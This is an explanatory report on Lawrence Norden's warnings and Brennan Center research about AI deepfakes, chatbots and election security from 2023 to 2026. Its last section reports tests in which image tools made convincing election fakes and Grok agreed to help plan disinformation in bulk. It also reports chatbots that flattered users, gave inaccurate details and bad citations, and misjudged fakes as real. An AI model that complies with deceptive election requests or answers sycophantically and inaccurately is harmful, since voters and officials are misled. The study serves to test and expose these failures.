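# Lawrence Norden on AI, deepfakes and protecting elections

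## What did Norden warn AI would do to elections, and how much of it happened?

Lawrence Norden is an American election lawyer and vice president of the Elections and Government Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. His work there includes election security, campaign finance, political violence and artificial intelligence, according to his Just Security profile, *Lawrence Norden*. Before turning to AI, he worked on voting machines and was the lead author of *The Machinery of Democracy* (2006), a study of electronic voting security. He sits on the board of advisers of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports state and local election offices. Since 2023 he has written and testified, often with colleagues, on how AI could deceive voters, burden the people who run elections and weaken trust in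 results.

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that convincingly shows someone saying or doing something they did not. Synthetic media is a broader term for anything AI has made or altered, including a campaign cartoon that no one would mistake for real. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a real recording as an AI fake. This excuse becomes more plausible as fakes become more common.

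### The 2023 Senate statement

In November 2023 Norden, then the program's senior director, gave a written statement to the AI Insight Forum, one of a series of meetings that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened on what Congress should do about AI. In *AI Insight Forum*, Norden (2023) sorted the risks into five areas: the information voters receive, election administration, election security, voter suppression, and public participation in policymaking. The risks to administration and security involve election offices, which might buy faulty AI tools or be fooled by an AI impersonation of a supervisor. The other risks involve voters and the agencies that ask the public for comment.

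Norden, borrowing a phrase from the security technologist Bruce Schneier, warned that AI will increase the "speed, scale, scope and sophistication" of threats to democracy. He added that "the threats may not be new, but they will become even more dangerous." He therefore saw rules for AI as only part of the remedy. He thought Congress would also have to deal with disinformation, foreign interference, dark money and attacks on election workers as problems in their own right.

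Norden documented cases of people making fakes, but he wrote about their effects mostly in terms of potential and risk. It is fairly easy to check whether people make fakes. Finding out whether voters believe them takes surveys or experiments, and it is harder still to show that this belief changed a result or lowered trust in elections.

People doctored images long before 2023, but generative AI made the work cheaper, easier and faster. Norden could already point to fake pictures of Donald Trump hugging the health official Anthony Fauci and to false material about a Chicago mayoral candidate on the eve of an election. He thought text deserved as much attention as pictures and sound. A propagandist can have a language model write many versions of one false story, then post so many of them that a platform's algorithm treats the story as a trend. A copy of an election office's website, or an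 invented news site, can make the story appear to have a real source. The journalism institute Poynter had shown that one person could build such a news site in minutes, and Norden noted that millions of eligible voters live in counties with no lasting local newspaper to contradict it. Distrust can grow even when no particular fake succeeds. Norden expected politicians in future elections to claim the liar's dividend, dismissing real evidence as fake, as he saw people already doing in the conflict in Israel and Gaza.

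Voter suppression means efforts to stop eligible people from voting, including lies about when, where or how to vote. Norden described deception as one way AI could assist it, such as through false reports of a disaster at a polling place, a fake image of election workers turning voters away, or chatbots that spread the wrong date. He expected chatbots to eventually hold conversations, detect a voter's mood from tone of voice and adjust their arguments to match.

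The other route is the mass voter challenge. Most states let a private citizen challenge another person's registration. To file challenges in bulk, a group compares the voter roll with outside records, such as change-of-address lists and tax data, and looks for mismatches. Each mismatch becomes a challenge that officials must investigate and the voter may have to answer. This matching is error-prone and flags eligible voters when two people share a name, a clerk transposes two digits, or a student forwards mail for a term. Norden warned that AI could scrape and compare the databases, fill in the challenge forms, and give flimsy evidence "a false veneer of mystique or sophistication."

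The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) reports that a handful of activists in Georgia used rudimentary list matching to challenge close to 100,000 registrations. In one Georgia county, a single organization challenged more than 6 percent of all registered voters. Activists have since taken up EagleAI, a program that draws on sources as doubtful as scraped funeral-home obituaries and prepares a challenge in a few clicks. At least one Georgia county approved it for maintaining its own rolls. However, the Center described EagleAI only as "seemingly" driven by AI, and there is much less evidence for what AI adds to mass challenges than for the challenges themselves, which are well documented. Norden asked state legislatures to shield voters from frivolous challenges and to limit the evidence, AI-assisted or otherwise, that a challenger may use. He also asked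 Congress to prohibit knowingly spreading false voting information with intent to deter voters.

The precedent for using AI to distort public participation dates from 2017, when bots sent the Federal Communications Commission millions of comments from fake constituents who wanted it to repeal its net neutrality rules. The software varied the wording to produce hundreds of thousands of "unique" comments, but their sentences and paragraphs all had the same structure, a pattern investigators could find. If one operator used a modern language model to write each comment from scratch, an agency that counted or summarized the comments would mistake them for broad public feeling. Norden wanted agencies to have the power to disregard comments that bots had sent fraudulently, while still accepting those that real people had drafted with AI's help. He also thought agencies could use AI to summarize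 comments, provided they met standards for accuracy and bias.

### From Slovakia to the 2024 election

The most alarming early case was in Slovakia, where an audio clip circulated two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both denied that the conversation took place. Šimečka's party finished second. In his Senate statement, Norden wrote that fakers had used AI "to possibly skew" the election. The word "possibly" matters because, although someone made a fake and timed it well, the fake may not have caused the party's loss.

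In January 2024, just before the New Hampshire primary, voters received calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to "save your vote" for the general election. The Brennan Center called it the first known use of AI voice cloning at significant scale to deter Americans from voting. A political operative later admitted to commissioning the calls. The fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, which directly supports Norden's point about cost, though it is only one case. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won the primary on write-in votes, but nobody knows how many people stayed home because of a call.

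By then many others were predicting worse. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), the AI researcher Oren Etzioni said he expected "a tsunami of misinformation" but could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. Experts in Fortune (2024) thought the greatest danger might be a loss of trust in everything people see and hear.

Many fakes did appear. The Atlantic Council (2024) listed false images of Trump under arrest and posing with Black supporters, and noted that the Justice Department had seized 32 web domains from a Russian influence operation called Doppelganger. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* adds a fake video of Vice President Kamala Harris that Elon Musk shared on X, and a fabricated assault accusation against her running mate, Tim Walz, that a former Florida deputy sheriff helped produce from Russia. In India, deepfakes of celebrities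 criticizing Prime Minister Narendra Modi went viral. Chatbots also spread falsehoods, though nobody had set them up to deceive. Norden's colleague Alice Clapman, in *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information* (2024), described how Grok was giving users of X the false answer that Harris could not move to the top of the Democratic ticket. An example of the liar's dividend came in August 2024, when Trump claimed that a real photograph of a crowd greeting Harris at a Detroit airport was an AI fabrication.

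### The case that the fear was overblown

Norden's side faces a serious challenge over how much these fakes affected the election. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that AI had a small influence on the elections of 2023 and 2024 compared with older forces, such as politicians' own willingness to lie. They give several reasons. Mass persuasion is difficult with any tool, and a new message must compete with many others to reach its audience. AI-driven microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to narrow groups, has shown limited results, and campaigns have made limited use of it. Party loyalty, identity and economic circumstances shape votes more than any piece of content does, and people have settled habits about whom to trust.

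Their evidence comes largely from research on political advertising. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections, and nine new experiments they ran also averaged zero. In another study, an eight-month social media campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had small but real effects on turnout. Researchers who removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election detected no change in turnout, polarization or candidate favorability. Simon and Altay see little reason to think that a cheap fake will move many votes if professionals with large budgets move so few.

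This is strong evidence about candidate choice, but it bears less on some of what Norden feared. A false claim that the polls open tomorrow instead of today can work without changing anyone's political opinions, as long as voters believe it for a few hours. Simon and Altay report that fact-checks reliably correct factual beliefs but barely affect votes, which suggests that factual beliefs are easier to change. Mass voter challenges and fake public comments do not depend on persuading voters. The Brennan Center had already conceded in its 2024 brief that AI would not "magically transform" the persuasiveness of disinformation against partisanship and motivated reasoning. Its concern was scale, since a small effect across millions of people could still matter in a close race. That argument is reasonable, but it describes a possibility rather than an observed effect.

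The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, a related analysis, describes a notable exception. AI-made content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates on a question, although the analysis finds no clear reason why it should do better than other content even there.

People who disagree with the sceptics most often cite Romania. The Oman Observer's *AI is starting to wear down democracy* recounts that a court there annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election, which government officials said had been tainted by a Russian influence operation using AI. So a result did change, by court order. But the officials described AI as one tool in the operation and did not isolate what it contributed.

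The two camps disagree less about the American election than their titles suggest. The Brennan Center acknowledged afterward that the worst cases, large-scale AI disinformation campaigns and attacks on election infrastructure, "did not come to pass," and that nobody had identified a direct, quantifiable effect on outcomes. It then argued that misuse of these tools was already eroding trust, but it offered no measurement of that erosion and admitted that such dynamics are difficult to measure. Simon and Altay counter that alarm about AI could itself lower trust and satisfaction with democracy. They also worry that AI draws attention away from voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials, both of which Norden listed as underlying threats in 2023. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much weight AI deserves relative to those threats.

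### The second AI election

Norden returned to the question in September 2026 with the AI policy researcher David Evan Harris. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026), which The Fulcrum reprinted as *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), opens by recalling the expectation that 2024 would be the "first AI election." Their case for concern in 2026 rests on tests of six popular AI models, whose election safeguards were easy to bypass. Norden had made another part of the argument a month earlier, in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). He said that use of chatbots for basic answers had "exploded" since 2024, and that about half of Americans now used them and one in four did so daily.

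This partly answers the sceptics. Weak safeguards let more people make convincing fakes, and heavy chatbot use creates a way to reach voters that hardly existed when most of the advertising experiments took place. Neither fact shows how many voters will believe what they see. Norden had some good news on that point, because the chatbots his team tested had disputed every election conspiracy theory put to them. He expected the falsehoods of 2026 to repeat familiar themes, such as rigged machines and untrustworthy mail ballots, which the chatbots could rebut. When Hendrix raised the danger of new claims made in real time, Norden agreed it was a worry.

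By then American campaigns were using synthetic media openly. In Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), Schneier, whose phrase Norden had borrowed, called the fears of 2024 "rather quaint" now that the president was posting AI-made images of himself as the pope on official accounts. In Texas, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm ran an ad with a computer-made version of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, as Reuters reported in *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). A conservative nonprofit followed with several more, which Tuquero (2026) examined for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*. This fits Norden's 2023 warning about deceptive content from campaigns and political groups fairly well. Foreign operators were active too. Deepfake celebrities spent weeks telling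 Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), and two Democratic members of the congressional intelligence committees blamed Russia for a campaign to discredit candidates.

On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a man who claimed to be a former pupil of Talarico and falsely accused him of sexual assault. The real former pupil told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that he was not the man in the video, which he called "very bad AI," and that Talarico had been a great teacher. He thought someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook account. Talarico did teach at the school named in the video. A detection tool rated the footage more than 99 percent likely to be AI-made, but such tools make mistakes, so the former pupil's denial is better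 evidence.

More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to Jessica Brandt in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The analysis firm Graphika and other researchers tied it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had pushed a similar false accusation against Walz in 2024. Copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares, according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News. The same report covers a second video, aimed at the Ohio Senate candidate Sherrod Brown, which the forensics expert Hany Farid called a "fairly low-tech fake," so such operations don't always need the best tools.

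A newer development was that chatbots repeated the false accusation. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot did so when people asked about it on the morning after the video appeared, according to checks by the monitoring company NewsGuard that Brandt cites. She attributes this to a data void, meaning that no reliable source has yet written about a claim, so a search finds mostly the planted material. According to the Reuters Institute analysis, AI content might have more effect in this situation. The case also limits the reassurance Norden took from his August results, which concerned old stories that had been rebutted for years.

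Two weeks later Talarico became the first Democrat Texas had elected to the Senate since 1988, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. The video did not lose him the seat, but it may have lost him votes. The view count can't show whether it did, because it doesn't separate Texans from other viewers, or people who believed the accusation from people who were only curious.

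## How should election offices prepare for AI?

The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire went to voters, but attackers could also use AI against the offices that run elections, as Norden described in his 2023 Senate statement. Nearly half of these offices have at most one full-time employee and nearly a third have none, according to the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023), a brief for which its staff interviewed election officials and security experts.

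### Threats to the offices

Norden put impersonation among the most serious threats. An election worker might get a call or email from someone who seems to be a supervisor at a voting-system company and wants a password. An attacker could also pose as an election official and give the public false information about procedures or results. Election offices have long faced phishing, messages that appear to come from a trusted source but are meant to steal data or plant malicious software. In 2016, Russian military intelligence sent phishing emails to 122 local election officials, and the FBI later confirmed that the hackers had breached two county elections departments. According to the Brennan Center brief, generative AI removes the spelling mistakes that used to give such emails away and lets a few people send many more of them.

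Norden also expected AI to make cyberattacks bigger, faster and harder for existing software to stop, and to put them within reach of individuals as well as hostile governments. Defenders can use AI too, for example to filter phishing emails. By April 2026 the company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that could find software flaws the best human experts would miss. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies so that they could repair their own systems first. Norden's colleague Derek Tisler, in The Fulcrum's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks*, called the new threat a difference of degree, because officials had spent years preparing for skilled foreign hackers. His point is more reassuring for a state voter database with a security team than for a clerk who works alone, since tools like this could greatly increase the number of capable attackers.

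An attacker can also disrupt an election office without breaking into anything. Since 2020, people who believe the election was stolen have swamped officials with public records requests, often sending the same text to many offices. When the requests are identical, a state association can draft one answer for everybody. But if attackers use AI to vary the wording and the records requested, every office has to write its own replies. Norden warned that AI could also be used to make phone calls that each seem to come from a different person. He gave no example of anyone using AI in these ways.

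Norden's remedies depended heavily on the federal government. He asked Congress to pay for sturdier election systems and for tools that detect AI-assisted attacks. He wanted more security advisers at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helped election offices with security, and more state "cyber navigators," specialists who work directly with local offices. To help officials prove who they are online, he suggested that CISA or the Election Assistance Commission create verified handles like those in Germany, which runs its own social media server for government offices so that an account's address shows it is genuine. Election websites were also hard to verify, because in 2023 only one election office in four used a .gov address, which only verified government bodies can get.

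### The Arizona exercise and the 2024 guide

In May 2024, *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) set out what election office staff could do before that November's election. The other two writers were Noah Praetz, who used to run elections in Cook County, Illinois, and Elizabeth Howard, a former deputy commissioner of Virginia's elections department.

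The guide opens with an exercise that Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, held with the Brennan Center and two other organizations in December 2023. Participants came from 14 of the state's 15 counties. Most worked in teams of eight to ten, each running an invented county on a budget too small to buy all the protections on offer. The organizers adjusted each team's scenario to match its purchases. They dropped the phishing attack, for instance, if the team had paid for anti-phishing training.

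Over two days the teams dealt with fake emails and texts asking for login details, a cloned voice citing a nonexistent court order, and AI-made photographs that seemed to show an election official involved in a crime. The organizers made all of this with free or cheap tools. They mostly didn't reveal which material was fake until the end of the second day. By then many participants had begun asking callers for credentials and checking claims in group chats with state staff and the police. One participant found the chaos "disorienting at first but easier to deal with" on day two.

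Harris and colleagues drew seven preparatory steps from the exercise. First, staff should try out AI tools, including voice cloners, to learn what an attacker can do. Second, the office should take control of its online presence by moving to a .gov website, registering accounts even on platforms it won't use, and searching regularly for impostors. Third, staff should rehearse a public correction until they can post it on every channel in under 30 minutes. Fourth, the office should use ordinary security measures, such as password managers and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The last three steps are to get to know local reporters and community groups well before the election, keep a contact list (on paper as well) for reporting incidents, and find a lawyer who has read the scenarios and will answer the phone on Election Day.

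Harris and colleagues acknowledge that very little of this is specific to AI. That is an advantage, because the same habits protect an office from a human impersonator or an ordinary hacker. To spot a fake, they suggest looking for lips that don't match the words, misplaced shadows and a head that never turns. These tips will go out of date sooner than the habits will, and Harris and colleagues warn that detection tools make mistakes and that the fakes keep improving.

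When an attack comes, Norden and his colleagues want staff to save the evidence first, including links, screenshots and recordings, because posts can disappear quickly. Staff would then alert the authorities, take any compromised system offline and ask platforms to remove the material. If a fake is starting to spread widely, the office would publish a correction and ask its local contacts to repeat it.

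### A false order to close early

In *The Danger of Deepfakes to Democracy*, Michael Waldman (2024) described a scenario tested by the Brennan Center, which he leads. On a hectic Election Day, a local official gets a call that appears to be from the secretary of state, saying a court has ordered the polls to close an hour early. The 2024 guide describes a similar case in which a cloned voice tells workers to keep the polls open for an extra hour. The early closing would do more damage because voters who arrive in the last hour would lose their chance to vote.

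The attacker needs a sample of the secretary's voice. A few seconds can be enough, and officials often speak in public. The attacker then types a script, and the software reads it in the cloned voice. Courts sometimes change polling hours on Election Day, so the order is plausible and staff can't ignore every such call.

Weeks before the election, the office gives every polling place a number to call about any unusual or urgent request. When the fake call comes, the worker in charge keeps the polling place open, hangs up and dials that number, not one the caller gave. The secretary's staff say there is no court order. The worker writes down the time and details of the call and saves any voicemail. The office then warns its other polling places, which may have had the same call, and tells its lawyer and the FBI. If voters have heard the false claim, the office publishes the correct closing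 time on its website and through local news outlets.

Unlike listening for a robotic tone, this method works however good the imitation is, but it fails if nobody answers. The guide therefore recommends keeping internal phone lines separate from public ones, so that a flood of calls can't block both. Staff can also agree on a code word in person and ask for it over the phone.

The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that training makes people follow it. Harris and colleagues report what participants did and said during the two days in Arizona, but they don't measure whether those participants' offices handled later attacks better than others. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) drew on five similar exercises that the center's staff held in five states to explore how AI threats might develop.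 Researchers could test the training directly by placing fake calls to trained and untrained offices and comparing how many staff in each group called back.

### Officials' own use of AI

Election offices also use AI. Norden noted in 2023 that some had used machine learning for years to filter spam, manage lists and make a first comparison of signatures on mail ballots. Others had begun using chatbots to answer basic questions from voters. He expected offices to try AI for translating materials, choosing polling places and even screening mail ballots for reasons to reject them.

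The harm from an error varies a great deal across these tasks. A clumsy social media post is embarrassing, but an error in signature matching can put an eligible voter's ballot at risk. In signature matching, software compares the signature on a ballot envelope with one on file. If it produces false mismatches more often for one group of voters, the result is biased even if nobody intended it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise distinguishes between help with proofreading ballots and judgments that affect whether someone can vote.

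Norden returned to the subject in December 2023 with an article in the Brennan Center's series with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He wrote it with Edgardo Cortés, a former Virginia elections commissioner, and CSET's Heather Frase and Mia Hoffmann. CSET's *Safeguards for Using Artificial Intelligence in Election Administration* (2023) describes the article as a study of AI's benefits and risks.

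The usual safeguard against AI errors is to have a person check the output. *AI Case Studies* (2026), from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, describes officials using AI to turn a procedures manual into poll-worker training with quiz questions, and the commission advises them always to verify the result. But Norden had pointed out that human supervisors missed many earlier AI errors. He therefore asked for federal standards and a certification process, so that a small office could tell which products met them. Once a system was in use, he wanted it audited and monitored. He also wanted federal money for this work and binding security rules for the companies that sell election systems.

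Norden's advice on chatbots became stricter. The Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, which he co-wrote in 2025, advises governments not to use generative chatbots to answer constituents' questions yet, because nobody can guarantee that the answers will be accurate. It accepts simpler chatbots that give answers people have vetted in advance, as long as officials keep testing the chatbots.

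The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026) found that 16 percent of local officials reported using AI at work, up from 5 percent in 2024, and 46 percent wanted government guidance on it. Most of those who used AI did so for routine jobs such as drafting posts and press releases, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). Standards for AI use would be easier to introduce now than after thousands of offices have bought AI software to check signatures.

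### The loss of federal support

Much of the advice in the 2024 guide depends on election offices being able to get help from CISA. In *Defending Democracy*, Norden (2026) told a forum of House Democrats that the agency carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for local election jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024. CISA also funded the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), where an office could learn that others were under the same attack.

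In 2025 the Trump administration ended that funding, and CISA laid off employees who worked against election disinformation, according to Axios' *Local election officials start looking to states after Trump cuts* (2025). The administration also disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence. Connecticut's secretary of the state, Stephanie Thomas, testified that her office had lost security briefings and de-escalation training, CT Mirror reported. Offices that copied the guide's contact list in 2024 now need to update their copies.

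Election officials' trust in CISA also fell. In June 2025 hackers broke into an Arizona website for political candidates and replaced their photographs with pictures of Iran's late leader Ruhollah Khomeini. Fontes, whose 2023 exercise had included CISA staff, delayed telling the agency about the breach because he had "lost confidence" in its good faith. Norden told Hendrix in August 2026 that many officials would refuse federal help even if Congress restored the money, partly because the people they had worked with were gone.

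States and former CISA specialists have filled some of the gap. By April 2026, at least 13 states had bought statewide membership in a sister network that still shares threat information, and the former CISA specialists had helped start the Election Security Exchange, which publishes advice for officials. That summer, Hendrix heard state administrators agree that they were ready for the midterms. Local officials were gloomier in a Brennan Center survey in January and February. Three-quarters said their state or local government had given them no extra resources to address the cuts, and only 6 percent thought the response had fully made up for the cuts.

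Norden returned to the cuts in June 2026 at a Senate Democratic forum for members of the Rules Committee and a task force on threats to elections. In his testimony, *State and Local Election Security Efforts* (Norden, 2026), he accused the administration of a concerted effort to undermine the midterms. He discussed AI only briefly, saying that even unsophisticated actors could now produce convincing falsehoods instantly, while fewer people were tracking them on social media.

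These falsehoods can put officials in danger. In the 2026 survey, 32 percent of local officials reported threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, down from 38 percent a year earlier. That figure includes demeaning comments; 14 percent reported threats specifically. The Brennan Center invited 8,760 officials and heard from 834, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Sixty-three percent worried that AI would make their work harder or more dangerous, but the survey doesn't show that AI caused any of the threats.

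### What small offices can afford

The guide doesn't estimate the cost of its seven steps. Some measures, such as a code word, a call-back number or multifactor authentication, cost almost nothing. Others require more staff than many offices have. An office with one employee can't easily keep up an on-call schedule, name a communications lead with a support team, or search for impostors every day starting the week before voting begins. Harris and colleagues suggest using federal election grants for public information campaigns and point to some free security services.

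Preparing for AI also competes with more basic needs for funding. In the 2026 survey, 80 percent of officials said their budgets must grow over the next five years, and they would be most likely to spend extra money on wages, poll workers and voting equipment. Limited budgets are a good reason to use Norden's cyber navigators, since one specialist can serve many counties.

### Paper records and audits

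Norden's main reason for confidence is the spread of paper records of votes. In 2016 about a quarter of votes had no paper record. By August 2026, he told Hendrix, virtually every vote in the country had one, except in Louisiana. If malicious software alters a machine's total, officials can count the paper ballots by hand.

Officials also have to check the paper ballots. In a post-election audit, they compare a sample of the ballots with the electronic count. The strongest kind, a risk-limiting audit, uses statistics to decide how many randomly chosen ballots they must check to confirm the winner, and a close race requires a larger sample. Norden told Hendrix that "we audit it," but the Brennan Center's 2023 brief found that audit requirements varied by state. As of 2022, eight states required no audit, 33 required workers to check sample ballots by hand, and only five required risk-limiting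 audits.

Paper records protect the vote count much better than they protect access to voting. Officials can use them to correct a wrong total days later, but they can't restore the vote of someone who found the polling place closed because a worker believed a cloned voice.

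## What did tests of AI chatbots, image generators and labels find?

A voter who doubts a picture online can look for a label saying that AI made it, or ask a chatbot. In 2026, Norden and his colleagues at the Brennan Center tested whether chatbots could help such a voter and whether AI products would make the fakes. The chatbots handled false written claims well but false pictures badly.

### How labels work

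A watermark is a mark placed in content to show that AI made it. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) describes watermarking as a primary response to AI images that people often can't tell from real ones. A visible watermark, such as a logo in the corner of a picture, can be cropped out by anyone. A hidden watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a detector designed for it can find. Compressing or resizing an image also changes its pixels, which can blur the pattern enough that the detector misses it.

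Provenance metadata is information attached to a file that records where it came from and whether AI made it. It can hold more detail than a watermark, such as the tool used and the date, and a digital signature can reveal whether someone has altered the record. But the metadata is stored separately from the picture within the file, so a screenshot doesn't keep it, and some programs drop it when they save a copy.

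Finding a company's mark in an image is good evidence that its tool made the image, but finding no mark proves very little, because the image may be a photograph, a fake from a tool that adds no marks, or a fake that has lost its mark. The voter may also be using the wrong detector. Norden told Hendrix that OpenAI's tool won't necessarily read what Google puts in a Gemini image. Companies keep the details of their hidden watermarks private, partly because someone who knew the pattern could erase it or add it to a real photograph. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a common standard for metadata, but it helps only if companies both write the metadata and check for it.

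In February 2024 Meta said it would label AI-made images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it found the industry's standard markers in them. Norden and Harris criticized the plan the next month in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. They argued that the plan would catch only images from tools that added markers, and that people who wanted to deceive voters could choose a tool that didn't.

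California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, has since made some of this labeling compulsory. Compliance Week reported that large developers must now put machine-readable and, in many cases, visible disclosures in AI-made images, video and audio, and give users a detection tool. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, the law covers providers with at least a million users. New duties under the European Union's AI Act began the same day, and all providers offering products in the EU had until December 2 to make their content detectable in some way.

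Early compliance was poor. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies and found that seven seemed to have no public detector. Of the others, only one had a detector that recognized every test image its own generator had made. Companies may improve as regulators begin to enforce the law, but better compliance won't fully answer the 2024 criticism. The California law doesn't require companies to make their marks readable by anyone else's tools, and a determined faker can still look for a generator that adds no marks.

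### The August 2026 study

Norden and six co-authors wrote *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, which the Brennan Center published in August 2026 after tests that began in February. He had worried that chatbots would become a new source of election falsehoods. Other researchers had found that chatbots flatter users and tend to end up agreeing with them.

For the first part, the researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. They drew on the biographies and social media feeds of real election deniers, and on questions people had asked Grok and other chatbots. They raised familiar theories about rigged voting machines, mass fraud, noncitizen voting and fake ballots that appear after the polls close. All six chatbots disputed every theory, even when the researchers kept pressing. Their tone was still sycophantic, and they often praised the user's patriotism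 before giving the evidence. Norden thought this might help, since studies suggest that suspicious people are easier to convince when nobody insults them.

The details were much less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. A third had a factual error and a third had broken links or misleading citations, which implies that about one in six had both. In an example from *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, by Norden's colleague Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026), Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. The mistake doesn't damage the argument, though Norden worried that errors like it could undermine the rebuttals. Some of the bad citations weren't the chatbots' fault, because many of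 the broken links pointed to Justice Department and CISA pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

In the second part, the researchers asked AI tools for deceptive images, video and audio about elections. Every tool made some convincing fakes. The results included a picture of someone pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo that put the number of ineligible voters in the millions, and an invented raid on people registering voters. Some tools added government seals or real officials without being asked. Norden was struck by how convincing the text in the images had become, since garbled lettering used to give fakes away.

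Some safeguards worked. Most chatbots refused to help plan such material in bulk. Grok agreed to help. Its response noted that some of the material could lead to civil unrest, but said its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. In later runs Grok left out that remark but still complied. ChatGPT's slower mode would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was marked as fictional, but its faster mode did not require the mark. Runway's video tool replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but Ahmed considered the change too easy to reverse.

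Norden and Ahmed name Claude, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Grok when they describe the study's chatbots, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Runway when they describe its media tools. The six chatbots and the six image generators therefore can't be the same six products. Anthropic, which makes Claude, doesn't offer photorealistic images, according to Indicator. A good result for Claude in the chatbot tests isn't evidence of how an image generator would behave.

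The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, including when they had generated the images themselves. Some described the events supposedly shown, or credited the picture to a real photographer. A chatbot that judges an image only by its appearance has to find a visible flaw, and good generators now leave few.

Chatbots also struggle with genuine pictures. In 2025 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots 10 images by photojournalists, and all seven failed to identify where the photographs came from (RNZ, 2025). Dedicated detectors are not a safe substitute either. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five of them for NewsGuard in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. Overall, the tools labeled authentic images as AI-made 13 percent of the time, and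 one did so 40 percent of the time. A politician seeking the liar's dividend could cite such a false alarm as proof that a real image is fake.

### The repeat tests

Once California's law was in force, images from the large generators should have carried data that a chatbot could check. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that when the Brennan Center repeated its detection test, most chatbots weren't checking for the data. Norden told Hendrix in August that one exception, Gemini, had begun to read the metadata and was performing better. He said it had also become more cautious, reporting what the metadata showed and advising the user to look for other evidence. This suggests that companies could fix much of the problem quickly, at least for images that still carry the data.

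In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran their spring tests on six image generators for *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* and found real safety improvements only at OpenAI. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in response to requests about election fraud, but now it produced cartoons. Its faster mode also no longer made a realistic version of the Homeland Security memo.

Two products got worse. Meta AI made a fake draft executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to do in April, though it garbled some of the text. Gemini's pictures were more realistic and no longer had the visible watermark they had in the spring. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that they kept a hidden watermark and that the other generators changed little. Finding the hidden watermark takes the right detector, so a voter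 scrolling past the picture would see no warning.

OpenAI's improvement may also be narrower than it looks. Within days, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator had produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of tests. The two findings can both be right, because the Brennan Center asked for scenes of election fraud and NewsGuard asked for images about candidates. A safeguard that detects ballots and drop boxes might miss an invented scandal about a candidate.

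### Why other audits found different error rates

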